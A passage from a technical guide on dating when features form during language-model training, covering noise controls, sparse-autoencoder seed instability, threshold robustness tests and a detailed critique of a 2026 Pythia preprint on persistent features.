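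This noise unit is still too small for some purposes. Both prompt sets use the same eight code patterns, so the unit doesn't include the effect of choosing other patterns. When Wilam used it to correct the agreement between profiles for noise, about 150 of 188 elements had corrected values above 1, the value for perfect agreement. Wilam therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling the patterns. A researcher who draws two samples from one text collection has a similar problem, because both samples share whatever is unusual about the collection.

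Dividing a score by its noise can create a false trend. In OpenCoder, the neurons' ordinary variation shrank during training. The response measured in units of that variation rose for 144 of 169 elements, while the raw response fell for 148. A threshold on the scaled response could date a birth to a period when the raw response was getting weaker, so the raw score is worth plotting too.

Repeating the measurement on one checkpoint also doesn't show how much the network itself fluctuates. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on the Ling 2.0 language models, separates noise in the evaluation from instability caused by randomness in training. Repeated measurements of a fixed network capture only the evaluation noise.

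Instability from training can be large. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Scores kept rising and falling between neighbouring checkpoints in every task category except machine translation, and the models' answers to many individual questions switched between right and wrong long after early training. The researchers measured this with the mean total variation:

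MTV = ( |L₂ − L₁| + |L₃ − L₂| + … + |Lₘ − Lₘ₋₁| ) / (m − 1)

Here L₁ to Lₘ are the scores at m successive checkpoints. Scores of 0.50, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.52 have an MTV of 0.033, although the net change is 0.02. Larger models did not have consistently lower MTVs.

Over the last fifth of the 13B model's checkpoints, its multiple-choice score averaged 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.029. If the scores were independent and roughly normal, about 40% of them would fall below a threshold of 0.50, and three consecutive scores would all meet it only 21% of the time. A researcher using that threshold could date the ability too late, or miss it entirely, even if the model had it throughout. These are task scores, and a feature's norm or firing rate may fluctuate less, but a presence score based on task performance would have the same problem.

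Nishida and colleagues reduced the fluctuations by averaging the weights of the most recent 2 to 20 checkpoints, or by taking a majority vote of their answers. *MaP* (2025) also found that merging four to eight checkpoints, saved 12.5 billion tokens apart, made most benchmark scores more stable. Merging makes births harder to date, however, because eight such checkpoints span 87.5 billion tokens and the merged network can combine copies from before and after a birth. The mathematical argument for averaging also assumes that neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. Nishida and colleagues consider this reasonable near the end of training, but it is a poor assumption for the first few thousand steps, when many features form, so a persistence window is safer there.

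### Training two dictionaries on one checkpoint

If a researcher trains a separate SAE at each checkpoint, the most important control is to train two on the same checkpoint and compare them as if they came from different ones. The network hasn't changed, so any apparent births are false.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the starting seed. Only 42% of entries had a match under the strict rule described earlier, which checks both encoder and decoder directions. A rule that treats every unmatched entry as a birth would count the other 58% as births, even though both SAEs were trained on the same checkpoint.

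Training more SAEs lowers the share of unmatched entries only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Reading the texts that activate an entry doesn't solve the problem either, because some unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. But its cosine similarity to the entry it was paired with in the other SAE was 0.10.

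Later studies found that the disagreement is concentrated in certain features and depends heavily on how researchers train the SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in another SAE 75% of the time, but most entries reappeared almost every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable entries fired less often, their descriptions were much more likely to mention word fragments, and removing them had much less effect on the model's predictions.

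In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs from three seeds on Pythia-70M and varied how many entries could be active at once. They called an entry stable if it had a match in both other SAEs.

| Study | Network and SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 entries | Entries shared by two SAEs | 42% |
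| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 entries | Entries shared by two SAEs | 30% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, 16,384 entries, 64 active | Average chance of reappearing in another SAE | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 entries, 64 active | Entries found in all three SAEs | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 entries, 128 active | Entries found in all three SAEs | 56% |
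| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 entries, 256 active | Entries found in all three SAEs | 3% |

The percentages use different matching rules, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that a researcher can't reuse an error rate from another study. The length of SAE training also matters. Among the entries that Lim and colleagues could clearly label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76% after a billion. SAEs at different checkpoints should therefore get the same amount of training, because a difference in SAE training could look like a change in the network.

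A second SAE can capture the same information as the first even when their entries don't match. Suppose one SAE has three entries with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Every entry's best match has a cosine of 0.67, so all three fail a cut-off of 0.7, although both sets span the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found this pattern on a larger scale. Its unstable entries rarely reappeared individually across seeds, but the spaces they spanned were much the same.

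False matches seem to be a smaller problem than missed ones. When Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which destroys any real correspondence, no entry had a match above 0.7. Their real matches also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output, since a high cosine doesn't guarantee that they do.

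The control can be used to correct an estimate of the birth rate. Suppose 45% of the entries at step 2,000 match an entry at step 1,000, while 60% match an entry in a second SAE at step 2,000. Counting every unmatched entry as new gives a birth rate of 55%. Subtracting the 40% that are unmatched in the control gives 15%, but this is too low because it applies the control's failure rate to new features, which have no earlier versions to match. If features that already existed match 60% of the time, then they make up 0.45/0.60, or 75%, of the entries, and the other 25% are new. This assumes that matching across checkpoints is no harder than matching across seeds. If it is harder, the true share of new features is below 25%.

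That calculation doesn't show which entries are new. To find out, a researcher could train three SAEs at each checkpoint and accept a birth only if the feature is missing from all three beforehand. A feature with a 75% chance of appearing in each SAE would be missing from all three 1.6% of the time. But a feature with a 5% chance would be missing 86% of the time, so the researcher should also require the feature to appear in every SAE after its birth.

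The researcher can also test the persistence window by training ten SAEs on one checkpoint, treating them as if they came from ten successive checkpoints, and running the whole rule. The equivalent test for a crosscoder is to train it on several copies of one checkpoint. Each entry's norm should be about equal across the copies, and a large difference would show how easily the crosscoder creates a false birth.

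### Testing labels, untrained networks and blocked training runs

If the presence score relies on labels, the rule should find nothing after the researcher shuffles them. For 31 of the Python elements, Wilam shuffled the labels that marked which prompts contained the element in its proper role. The real profiles were at least 7.2 times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles from shuffled labels.

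Shuffling the labels is too easy a test for a probe, because the same word may get different labels in different places, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing words. Truong describes a harder control from Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, which makes memorization possible. In a later study, Voita and Titov reported accuracy at one layer of 97.5% on the real labels and 91.9% on the random ones. A researcher using a 90% threshold would have recorded a birth for a meaningless category.

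The rule can also be tested on an untrained network. Wilam trained probes to tell whether a Python element was in its proper role. Before the network had any training, probes on its hidden neurons already had a median accuracy of 80%. At the first trained checkpoint, after 4.19 billion tokens, probes on the main activations were 99.8% accurate. A low accuracy threshold would have counted the elements as present from the start, while a high one would have placed nearly all the births between the start of training and that first checkpoint.

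Random chance is also too low a baseline for Wilam's groups of the most responsive neurons. Two random groups of 5% of the neurons would overlap by 5%, but Wilam measured a 28% overlap in the untrained network. Some neurons therefore respond consistently to the prompts before training. A plausible description of a feature doesn't prove that training created it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic interpretability scores for SAE features could not separate trained networks from random ones.

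However, an untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways besides the missing feature. A better control is a network that has trained normally but could not have formed the feature. Howe built such networks to test whether researchers can forecast when a small language model will learn to copy repeated text. Howe trained some on a synthetic language without repetition, where copying would not help predict the text. Others had only one layer, and the mechanism behind copying needs more than one.

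Howe's warning sign was an attention head that attends to the previous token. Such a head usually forms before copying begins. In 10 networks trained without repetition, the sign never reached its threshold, so it gave no false alarms. Howe then designed a language in which the previous token was useful for another reason, and the sign gave false alarms in all 10 networks that could not learn copying. A combined rule, which also required an early sign of copying in the model's output, gave no false alarms in any of the 33 networks blocked from learning copying.

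This is good evidence that the combined rule works much better, but after 33 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. With five blocked runs, the minimum Howe allows, it could be as high as 45%.

The same approach could test a rule for plural-noun features. A researcher could train a small network on text in which every noun and verb is singular, then use the rule to look for a plural feature. If the rule finds one, that feature is probably responding to something else, such as words that end in "s".

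### A settling rule that produced false dates

Wilam's November 2026 preprint on when groups of neurons settle provides an example of a rule failing. Settling is the opposite of a birth, but the method is similar because a score must cross a threshold and stay past it.

The study covers 169 Python elements and 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The first 20 checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. After that, each checkpoint comes at 1.25 times the token count of the one before. At each checkpoint, Wilam listed the 7,373 neurons (5%) that responded most to each element. Wilam used the duplicate prompt sets to measure the noise unit, which is the 16% of each list that changes when only the prompts change.

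The original rule compared the list at each checkpoint with the list at a partner checkpoint trained on 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. The score was the share of the list that remained at the partner checkpoint, and the threshold was 0.70. This rule gave 12 false dates at 1.527 trillion tokens.

Wilam first checked whether that checkpoint was faulty, but its two prompt sets agreed about as well as those at neighbouring checkpoints. The cause was how far apart the compared checkpoints were. The median score was 0.73 with the closest partners and 0.61 with the most distant ones. Near the end of the record, only the closest partners remained, because the more distant ones would have fallen after training stopped. For one element, the same checkpoint failed with a score of 0.611 when its partner was at 1.56 times the tokens, but passed with 0.717 when its partner was at 1.25 times.

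Using a fixed number of steps between partners did not solve this. That version gave 13 dates, again all at one checkpoint. That checkpoint's partner was 29,865 steps away, the shortest gap in that part of the record.

The rule gave false dates for all 169 elements on the final branch, where the developers gradually lowered the learning rate. The branch has 24 checkpoints but adds only about 6% more tokens, so the lists had little time to change between checkpoints.

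Wilam's corrected rule accepts a date only if it meets five conditions:

1. The score crosses the threshold within the record, so a series that starts above the threshold doesn't count.
2. At least one checkpoint before the crossing is below the threshold.
3. At least two checkpoints follow the crossing.
4. The version with partners at a fixed ratio of tokens and the version with partners at a fixed number of steps agree.
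5. In the fixed-ratio version, the score stays above the threshold to the end of the record for every available distance between partners. Wilam divides the distances into four ranges for this check.

The first two conditions overlap, but together they rule out all 169 false dates on the final branch. The third and fourth deal with the end of the main record, and the fifth prevents the result from depending on one convenient partner. With these conditions, none of the 169 elements had a settling date. The fixed-step version still gave 13 dates, but the fixed-ratio version supported none of them.

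Wilam set the original rule before reading the data but corrected it afterwards, in four recorded steps, so the result of 0 of 169 is not preregistered. Changing a rule because its dates look wrong can also make it so strict that it never finds anything. But some evidence for continued change doesn't depend on the rule. Near the end of training, after Wilam subtracted the prompt noise, the remaining change in the lists over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice that noise.

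### Inserting births with known dates

A rule that reports no false births may be unable to detect real ones. To check, a researcher can add an artificial birth to a real series of scores for an absent feature and see whether the rule dates it correctly. Using a real series keeps the noise realistic, including any correlation between neighbouring checkpoints.

Wilam tested the corrected rule by inserting artificial settling into the measured series at five dates between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The settling was either abrupt or gradual, and each combination of date and type had 338 draws.

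| Inserted change | Share that the rule detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any of the five dates | 99.1–99.4% |
| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None | 0% (no false dates in 338 series) |

The rule could therefore have detected abrupt settling at any of these dates, but the study can't exclude gradual settling after about 500 billion tokens, because late gradual changes were still under way when the record ended. The rule also tended to give dates that were too late, so Wilam treats any date it produces as an upper bound.

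If the 338 unaltered series are independent, they imply a false-date rate below about 1%. But they came from the same data that Wilam used to correct the rule. Series from a new model would be a stronger test because they could contain a problem that the five conditions do not cover.

Late dates are a particular problem when features form at different speeds. Suppose an absent feature scores 0.05, the threshold is 0.20, and there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. A researcher inserts a birth that starts just after step 1,000 and eventually raises the score to 0.45:

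| Shape of the inserted birth | First checkpoint at or above 0.20 |
|---|---|
| Abrupt | 2,000 |
| Steady rise over 4,000 steps | 3,000 |
| Steady rise over 16,000 steps | 7,000 |

All three births began together, but their dates are up to 5,000 steps apart. A persistence window would not remove this difference. Researchers should therefore report the average delay for each shape, and insert weak births as well as strong ones. In a related test, Truong found that the method detected an artificial signal only when it was much larger than the corresponding signal in the real data.

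Adding an artificial birth to the scores tests only the threshold and the window. To test the SAE as well, the researcher can choose some tokens and add a new direction to their activations at every checkpoint after a known date, then train the SAEs as usual. This takes much more compute, but it can show whether the SAE learns the feature late, splits it into several entries or misses it.

### Varying the threshold, window and spacing

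The researcher should next rerun the analysis with nearby values of θ and W and with different subsets of the checkpoints. Changing the spacing can expose errors that a range of thresholds would miss. The made-up series in the previous section had these scores:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

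With θ at 0.20 and W = 3, the birth falls between steps 4,000 and 8,000. If the researcher keeps only the checkpoints at steps 0, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000, the birth falls between steps 2,000 and 8,000, which is less precise but consistent with the full record. The other four checkpoints alone give an unconfirmed birth between steps 4,000 and 16,000, which is also consistent.

With θ at 0.30, the full record puts the birth between steps 16,000 and 32,000. The first subset, without the dip at step 16,000, puts it between steps 2,000 and 8,000. These intervals don't overlap, so the date depends on whether the researcher happened to include the step-16,000 checkpoint. Reporting the whole range, from 2,000 to 32,000, would be better than choosing between them.

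Another useful test is to cut off the end of the record and run the rule again. A confirmed birth early in training should keep its date. If dates cluster near the end wherever the record stops, the rule is probably causing the cluster. This test would probably have exposed Wilam's 12 false dates, because the shortage of distant partners would have moved with the end of the record.

Choices made before the threshold need to be tested the same way. Wilam repeated the analysis with six definitions of which neurons count as responding strongly, which gave lists of 744 to 14,424 neurons. None produced a settling date. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice of 5%, although all six analyses used the same prompts and training run.

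### Repeating the training run

A birth date that passes all the tests so far on one training run may still differ in another. To check, a researcher has to retrain the network with a different random seed. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings, and they learned to copy repeated text between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A date from only one of them, even if precise to 50 steps, would have been a poor guide to when copying usually appears.

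The order of events was more consistent than their dates. In all 30 runs, the previous-token head reached its threshold before copying began, with a median gap of 975 steps. When the head formed early, copying also tended to begin early. The gap between two dates in the same run can therefore be reliable even when each date varies a lot between runs.

Repeated runs are expensive for large models, and most public suites provide only one run for each configuration, though some Pythia sizes have more. Dahiya and Blondin used ten runs of Pythia-160M, and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* used ten of Pythia-410M. Runs are easiest to compare through a labelled concept or a specific behaviour, because comparing SAE entries would mix differences between SAE seeds with differences between networks.

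Changing the training settings is a harsher test. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between the warning sign and copying became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size had a similar effect. Across 80 runs, copying came at a fairly constant multiple of the time of the warning sign, with a median of about 1.19. A persistence window with a fixed number of steps could therefore suit one learning rate but be too short for another.

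Fresh runs also let the researcher test a rule without adjusting it to the results. Howe fixed a forecast that copying would begin 825 to 1,125 steps after the warning sign, then tested it on new networks. It was right for all 10 networks with a wider design and less repetition, and for 9 of the 10 trained on a new language. After finding that the gap depended on the learning rate, Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a range of multiples and tested it on five more networks, all of which fell within the range. Wilam's corrected settling rule still needs to be tested on a model that was not used to make the corrections.

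## A published case: feature births in two Pythia models

An unreviewed May 2026 preprint by Stecher and colleagues is the nearest published example of the whole procedure. They defined when a feature is present, followed features across checkpoints, picked out those that lasted and tested what they do. Their main claim is that about 50 features in each of two models mostly form in the first 1% of training, last to the end and have a disproportionate effect on the model's behavior. The appendices contain enough data to recheck several of the conclusions.

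### How the study worked

The models were Pythia-160M, with 12 layers, and Pythia-410M, with 24. Stecher and colleagues used the checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They examined layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of the smaller model and layers 4, 11, 17 and 23 of the larger one. Numbering starts at zero, so layers 11 and 23 are the last. They trained a separate TopK SAE for each combination of model, layer and checkpoint, 56 in all, and then applied these rules:

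1. A feature is alive if it fires on at least 0.5% of the sampled tokens.
2. Hungarian matching links features at neighbouring checkpoints, with a correlation cut-off of 0.5.
3. A live feature with no match at the previous checkpoint is a birth.
4. A feature is persistent if its lineage is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

The birth date is therefore a first crossing. The four-of-six rule doesn't change any dates and only selects which features to study further.

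The alive criterion alone is weak evidence of learning. In Pythia-160M, 3,327 features met it at step 0, before any training, and only 2,408 met it at the end.

| Result | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 51 | 49 |
| Share of these present by step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
| Rise in prediction error when all are removed together | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Survival to the end, broadest quarter of features born by step 1,000 | 43% | 38% |
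| Survival to the end, narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| AUC for predicting persistent features from step 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A loss increase of 0.90 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5, and for 0.52 nats the factor is about 1.7. Removing equal-sized groups of less stable broad features, or of narrow features, raised the loss much less.

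Broad features, which fire in many different contexts, probably do survive better, but the rules exaggerate the difference. A narrow feature is more likely to be close to the 0.5% limit, so a small change in the SAE can make it count as dead.

A feature also seems to need more than survival to count as persistent. If most of the 3,198 features alive in Pythia-160M at step 1,000 were new, a 43% survival rate would leave about 340 survivors in the broadest quarter alone, yet only 37 of the persistent features date from then. An appendix gives two further criteria. The feature's direction must sharpen steadily, and the feature must be a "root", which is a broad feature with at least 10 narrower ones beneath it. The narrower features tend to fire where the root also fires.

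### A persistence rule that favours early births

No feature born after step 40,000 can meet the four-of-six rule, because only three checkpoints remain from step 80,000 onward. The rule therefore excludes every birth in the last 72% of training, however long the feature lasts.

Stecher and colleagues checked the rule by making it stricter in Pythia-160M:

| Checkpoints required | Persistent features | Born by step 1,000 | Born later | Early share |
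|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 51 | 37 | 14 | 73% |
| 5 of 6 | 43 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| 6 of 6 | 37 | 37 | 0 | 100% |

The number of early features is 37 in every row. Their share rises only because the stricter rules remove features born later, and a feature born after step 1,000 can't be present at all six checkpoints. The rising share is therefore not stronger evidence that these features form early, although the paper interprets it that way.

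The same pattern would appear if features had no tendency to form early. Suppose 10 features are born at each of the six checkpoints and none dies. Requiring a feature to be present at four or more checkpoints leaves 30 features, a third of them born at step 1,000. Requiring at least five leaves 20, half of them born at step 1,000, and requiring all six leaves only the 10 born at step 1,000.

The constant 37 also suggests that the study counted only unbroken lineages that reached the end of training. Such a lineage is present at six checkpoints if it began by step 1,000, five if it began at step 10,000 and four if it began at step 40,000. If so, requiring more checkpoints would only require an earlier birth and would not test persistence.

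On that reading, 37 of the persistent features were born by step 1,000, another 6 by step 10,000 and another 8 by step 40,000. This is still good evidence of early formation among the features that could qualify. The early count could be too low, since a feature that an SAE missed at step 10,000 would appear to be born at step 40,000.

Some of the 37 features may predate training. The preprint reports that 39% of the 51 persistent features had a precursor in the untrained network, rising to 47% and 54% under the stricter rules. Each percentage corresponds to 20 features. Another passage says that 35% of early persistent features were already weakly active at step 0, though it may use a different definition. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training strengthens existing structure rather than building all of it from scratch.

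A shorter window would reduce the bias. For example, He and colleagues tested when broad word categories became readable from the output weights of Pythia-160M. They required a probe's accuracy to stay above a threshold for three successive checkpoints out of 32, so only a category that first passed at one of the last two checkpoints would be impossible to confirm.

The comparison would be even fairer if every feature had the same follow-up time, which the existing checkpoints nearly allow. Features born by step 1,000 could be checked at step 40,000, those born by 40,000 at 80,000, and those born by 80,000 at 120,000. Each group would have to survive about 40,000 steps. The preprint's survival curves account for features still alive when the record ends, but they compare broad features with narrow ones rather than early births with late ones.

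### Whether births slowed 40-fold

The preprint reports that features form, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The data cannot show a 40-fold fall within the first 1,000 steps, because the only checkpoints from that period are steps 0 and 1,000. Comparing them gives a single count of births, which is enough to calculate an average rate but not a trend.

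The comparison with later training is testable. The preprint divides training into three phases and counts births at the level of tokens, so a new feature that fires on 500 sampled tokens contributes 500 events:

| Birth events, in thousands | First phase | Middle phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,414 | 287 | 82 |

Converting these counts to rates requires knowing where the first phase ends. The description "first 1%" points to step 1,000, but the preprint also analyses successive transitions within the phase, which would require at least one more checkpoint, at step 10,000. The ratio of the early rate to the later rate differs greatly between the two:

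| Events counted | Model | First phase ends at step 1,000 | First phase ends at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | Pythia-160M | 750 | 70 |
| Births | Pythia-410M | 540 | 51 |
| Births, deaths and changes in breadth | Pythia-160M | 280 | 26 |
| Births, deaths and changes in breadth | Pythia-410M | 330 | 31 |

Every version shows a large slowdown, but the figure of 40 is not a reliable measure of its size. Token-level counts also give broad features more weight, so the count will fall if later features are narrower, even when just as many are born.

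Long intervals exaggerate the slowdown because they hide short-lived features. Suppose 100 features are born every 1,000 steps throughout training and last 2,000 steps on average, with a constant chance of disappearing at each step. Starting from none at step 0, the checkpoints would show:

| Interval | New features found at the end | Apparent births per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 79 | 79 |
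| 1,000 to 10,000 | 198 | 22 |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 40,000 to 80,000 | 200 | 5 |

The birth rate appears to fall 16-fold even though it never changes. Matching errors have a similar effect. If differences between SAEs cause 1,000 false births at every checkpoint, they add 1,000 births per 1,000 steps to the first interval but only 25 per 1,000 steps to a 40,000-step interval, a 40-fold difference.

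These errors don't explain the whole slowdown, because the number of events also falls sharply. If the first phase ends at step 1,000, Pythia-160M has 1,288,000 birth events in one interval and 245,000 in the next five combined. Ge and colleagues, who used many more checkpoints, also found that most features begin to form around step 1,000.

More checkpoints before step 1,000 would show how much goes undetected in the first interval. He and colleagues found that 24% of the features in Pythia-1B's output weights peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted the dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share was 0.02%. Some of these features may describe the random starting weights, and features of weights need not behave like features of activations. Still, a schedule that jumps from step 0 to step 1,000 would miss most of this early rise and decay.

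### Firing patterns and directions

Stecher and colleagues measured how much each persistent feature changed between successive checkpoints. The change in its firing pattern (one minus the correlation) was within 5% of its final level by step 1,000, while the change in its direction (one minus the cosine) kept shrinking until the end of training. They conclude that a feature's function settles long before its direction does.

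The matching rule biases the comparison toward this result. It accepts only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5, so no matched feature can have a firing change above 0.5, but its direction can change by any amount. A feature that kept its direction but started firing on different tokens would lose its lineage and drop out of the comparison.

The conclusion is still plausible, because Xu and colleagues also found that directions keep moving after features have acquired their final meaning, and they did not match features by firing pattern. Repeating the Pythia analysis with features matched by direction would show how much the result depends on the matching rule.

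### Predicting which features will last

If the persistent features can be identified at step 1,000, a developer could study them long before training ends. Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict which features would persist based on how each one fires at that checkpoint. An AUC of 0.80 means that, given one feature that will persist and one that won't, the classifier ranks the persistent one higher 80% of the time.

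Only 37 of the 3,198 live features in Pythia-160M were future persistent features, which makes this result much less useful than it sounds. The classifier's top 37 candidates included 4 of them, about nine times the 0.4 expected by chance, but that is a precision of only 10.8%. Its top 370 candidates included about 17, and precision fell to 4.6%. The classifier can narrow a search but can't reliably identify individual features.

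The test is also partly circular. A feature counts as persistent only if it has at least 10 narrower features beneath it, and one of the strongest predictors is how many it has at step 1,000. The classifier may therefore partly be predicting that broad features stay broad.

Stecher and colleagues tested the classifier on each layer after training it on the others, and their preprint reports an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 of Pythia-160M. But no feature in that layer became persistent. An AUC compares persistent features with others, so it can't be calculated without at least one, and the reported value needs an explanation.

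### The collapse of layer 11

Layer 11 of Pythia-160M changed abruptly between steps 80,000 and 120,000:

| Layer 11 of Pythia-160M | Step 80,000 | Step 120,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live features | 612 | 39 | 37 |
| Average length of the activations | 62 | 99 | 108 |
| Largest single activation value | 108 | 15 | 15 |
| Effective rank | 84 | 28 | 13 |

Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations mainly vary in. By the end, most of the variation was in about 13 of the 768 dimensions, and the remaining 37 features fired on every token.

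A failed SAE could produce the same drop in live features. Stecher and colleagues tested this by training an SAE on 10 times as much data, and it found 38 live features instead of 37. They conclude that the collapse is a property of the network. The last three rows of the table support this conclusion, because those measurements don't use an SAE.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, had already described what is probably the same event. In Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters, the last layer's activations abruptly began to point in similar directions late in training. They attribute this to the output weights having too few dimensions to score about 50,000 tokens. When they limited the rank of the output weights in several models, performance noticeably worsened once the rank fell below about 1,000.

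The two papers differ on whether the collapse affects behaviour. Stecher and colleagues report that validation loss kept falling throughout and that the change was visible only in the layer's internals. Godey and colleagues found that prediction error on the training corpus rose late in training in Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Pythia-160M's final checkpoint also did worse than its best one on all the benchmarks they report, with accuracy on science questions falling from 79.6% to 73.4%. Stecher and colleagues had only three checkpoints from step 80,000 onward, so they could easily have missed a rise in loss between them.

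The collapse makes the evidence for individual feature deaths in this layer unreliable. Even the SAE trained on more data reconstructed the layer so badly that using its output was barely better than replacing every activation with the average, so it can't show which features the network has lost. Fitting probes for the old features at step 120,000 would be a better test.

It also distorts another of the preprint's main results, that the persistent features "recruited" 64% of all live features into their hierarchy by the end of training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share in the hierarchy rose from 45% to 62%, but the number of features in it rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. The share rose mainly because the number of live features fell by 820, with 573 of those lost from layer 11. In Pythia-410M, whose last layer did not collapse, the share reached 53%.

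### Small SAEs and repeated seeds

Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on only about 128,000 tokens. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion, more than 60,000 times as many, to train the two SAEs that shared only 42% of their entries. They also found that agreement between SAEs increases with training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested training lengths from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of entries almost never reappeared in another SAE.

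The small budget matters less for broad features. The average entry is active only about 83 times during SAE training, but a feature just common enough to count as alive would be active about 640 times. Rare features are the most likely to be affected, but the alive criterion excludes them.

To address the concern about seeds, the preprint includes results from three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two for Pythia-410M, along with SAEs trained for longer. The number of persistent features varied by no more than 12% across seeds, and features that were broad at birth always made up at least 70% of them. In Pythia-410M, removing the persistent features always hurt performance more than removing less stable broad ones.

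These checks make it unlikely that the main results came from one lucky seed, but similar totals don't show that the same features appear with every seed. Two seeds could each yield 50 persistent features, with only 25 in common.

Even if repeated with other seeds, the study could also confuse features that last with features that SAEs find easily, because a feature counts as persistent only if it turns up in several separately trained SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* examined a single fixed network, and even there, removing the SAE entries that nearly always reappeared did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was chosen to account for how often the entries fire.

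So the features that SAEs find most reliably should matter more even if the network never changed. The comparison with less stable broad features controls for breadth but not for how reliably SAEs find a feature. A researcher could train six SAEs on the final checkpoint, select broad features that appear in at least four of them, and measure how much removing those features raises the loss. If the increase were also about 0.90 nats, the features' training history would add little to the explanation.

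### Which features carry the removal cost

The most surprising result is in an appendix. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label the 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M from the eight tokens that activated each one most strongly, and then removed two groups of features separately:

| Features removed | Number | Rise in prediction error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled with high or medium confidence | 32 | 0.001 nats | −0.31 to 0.17 |
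| Labelled with low confidence | 19 | 0.91 nats | 0.06 to 2.55 |

The 32 clearer features include discourse markers such as "however", word endings and legal boilerplate. Removing them together made almost no difference. Nearly all of the effect came from removing features whose strongest tokens were fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, pieces of web formatting, or the symbol that replaces unreadable text. The intervals overlap slightly and the second is very wide, so the exact split is uncertain.

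Stecher and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result only reflects how text is divided into tokens. They reply that all 51 features meet their criteria, including the ones with clear meanings. This supports the claim that readable, long-lived features exist, but it doesn't show that those features are important, since removing them while keeping the other 19 had no measurable effect.

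The 19 features probably do more than their labels describe. If together they fired on 5% of tokens, and removing them affected only those tokens, the error there would have to rise by about 18 nats on average. A uniform guess among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has an error of only about 11 nats. The features must therefore fire on many more tokens, or affect the predictions for later tokens. The eight strongest examples are poor evidence of what such a feature does.

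The result also contrasts with Bayazit and colleagues, who found that low-level or uninterpretable features faded in Pythia-1B while grammar detectors became stronger. But they measured effects on verb agreement, whereas Stecher and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary text. A feature for broken characters could greatly affect prediction error without affecting verb agreement.

Early features are more important than late ones in some layers but not in all. In Pythia-410M, Stecher and colleagues compared broad features from step 1,000 with specialised features from the end of training, and measured how much removing each kind disturbed the layer's activations. Per feature, the early ones had 6.3 times the effect of the late ones in layer 4 and 6.7 times in layer 17. The ratio was 1.2 in layer 23, and in layer 11 the late features had more than twice the effect of the early ones.

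None of the early features in layer 17 met the persistence criterion, even though removing them had a clear effect. Stecher and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion, not the early screening, excluded them. Anyone who used the four-of-six rule to choose which features to study would have missed them.

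## Ranking features by birth time

With birth dates for many features, a researcher can rank them and look for what the early ones have in common. Rankings are easier to compare between training runs than dates, because two runs can form the same features in the same order at different speeds. But many pairs of features can't be ranked because they form between the same two checkpoints, and changing the threshold for counting a feature as born can reverse the order of other pairs.

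### Ties and overlapping intervals

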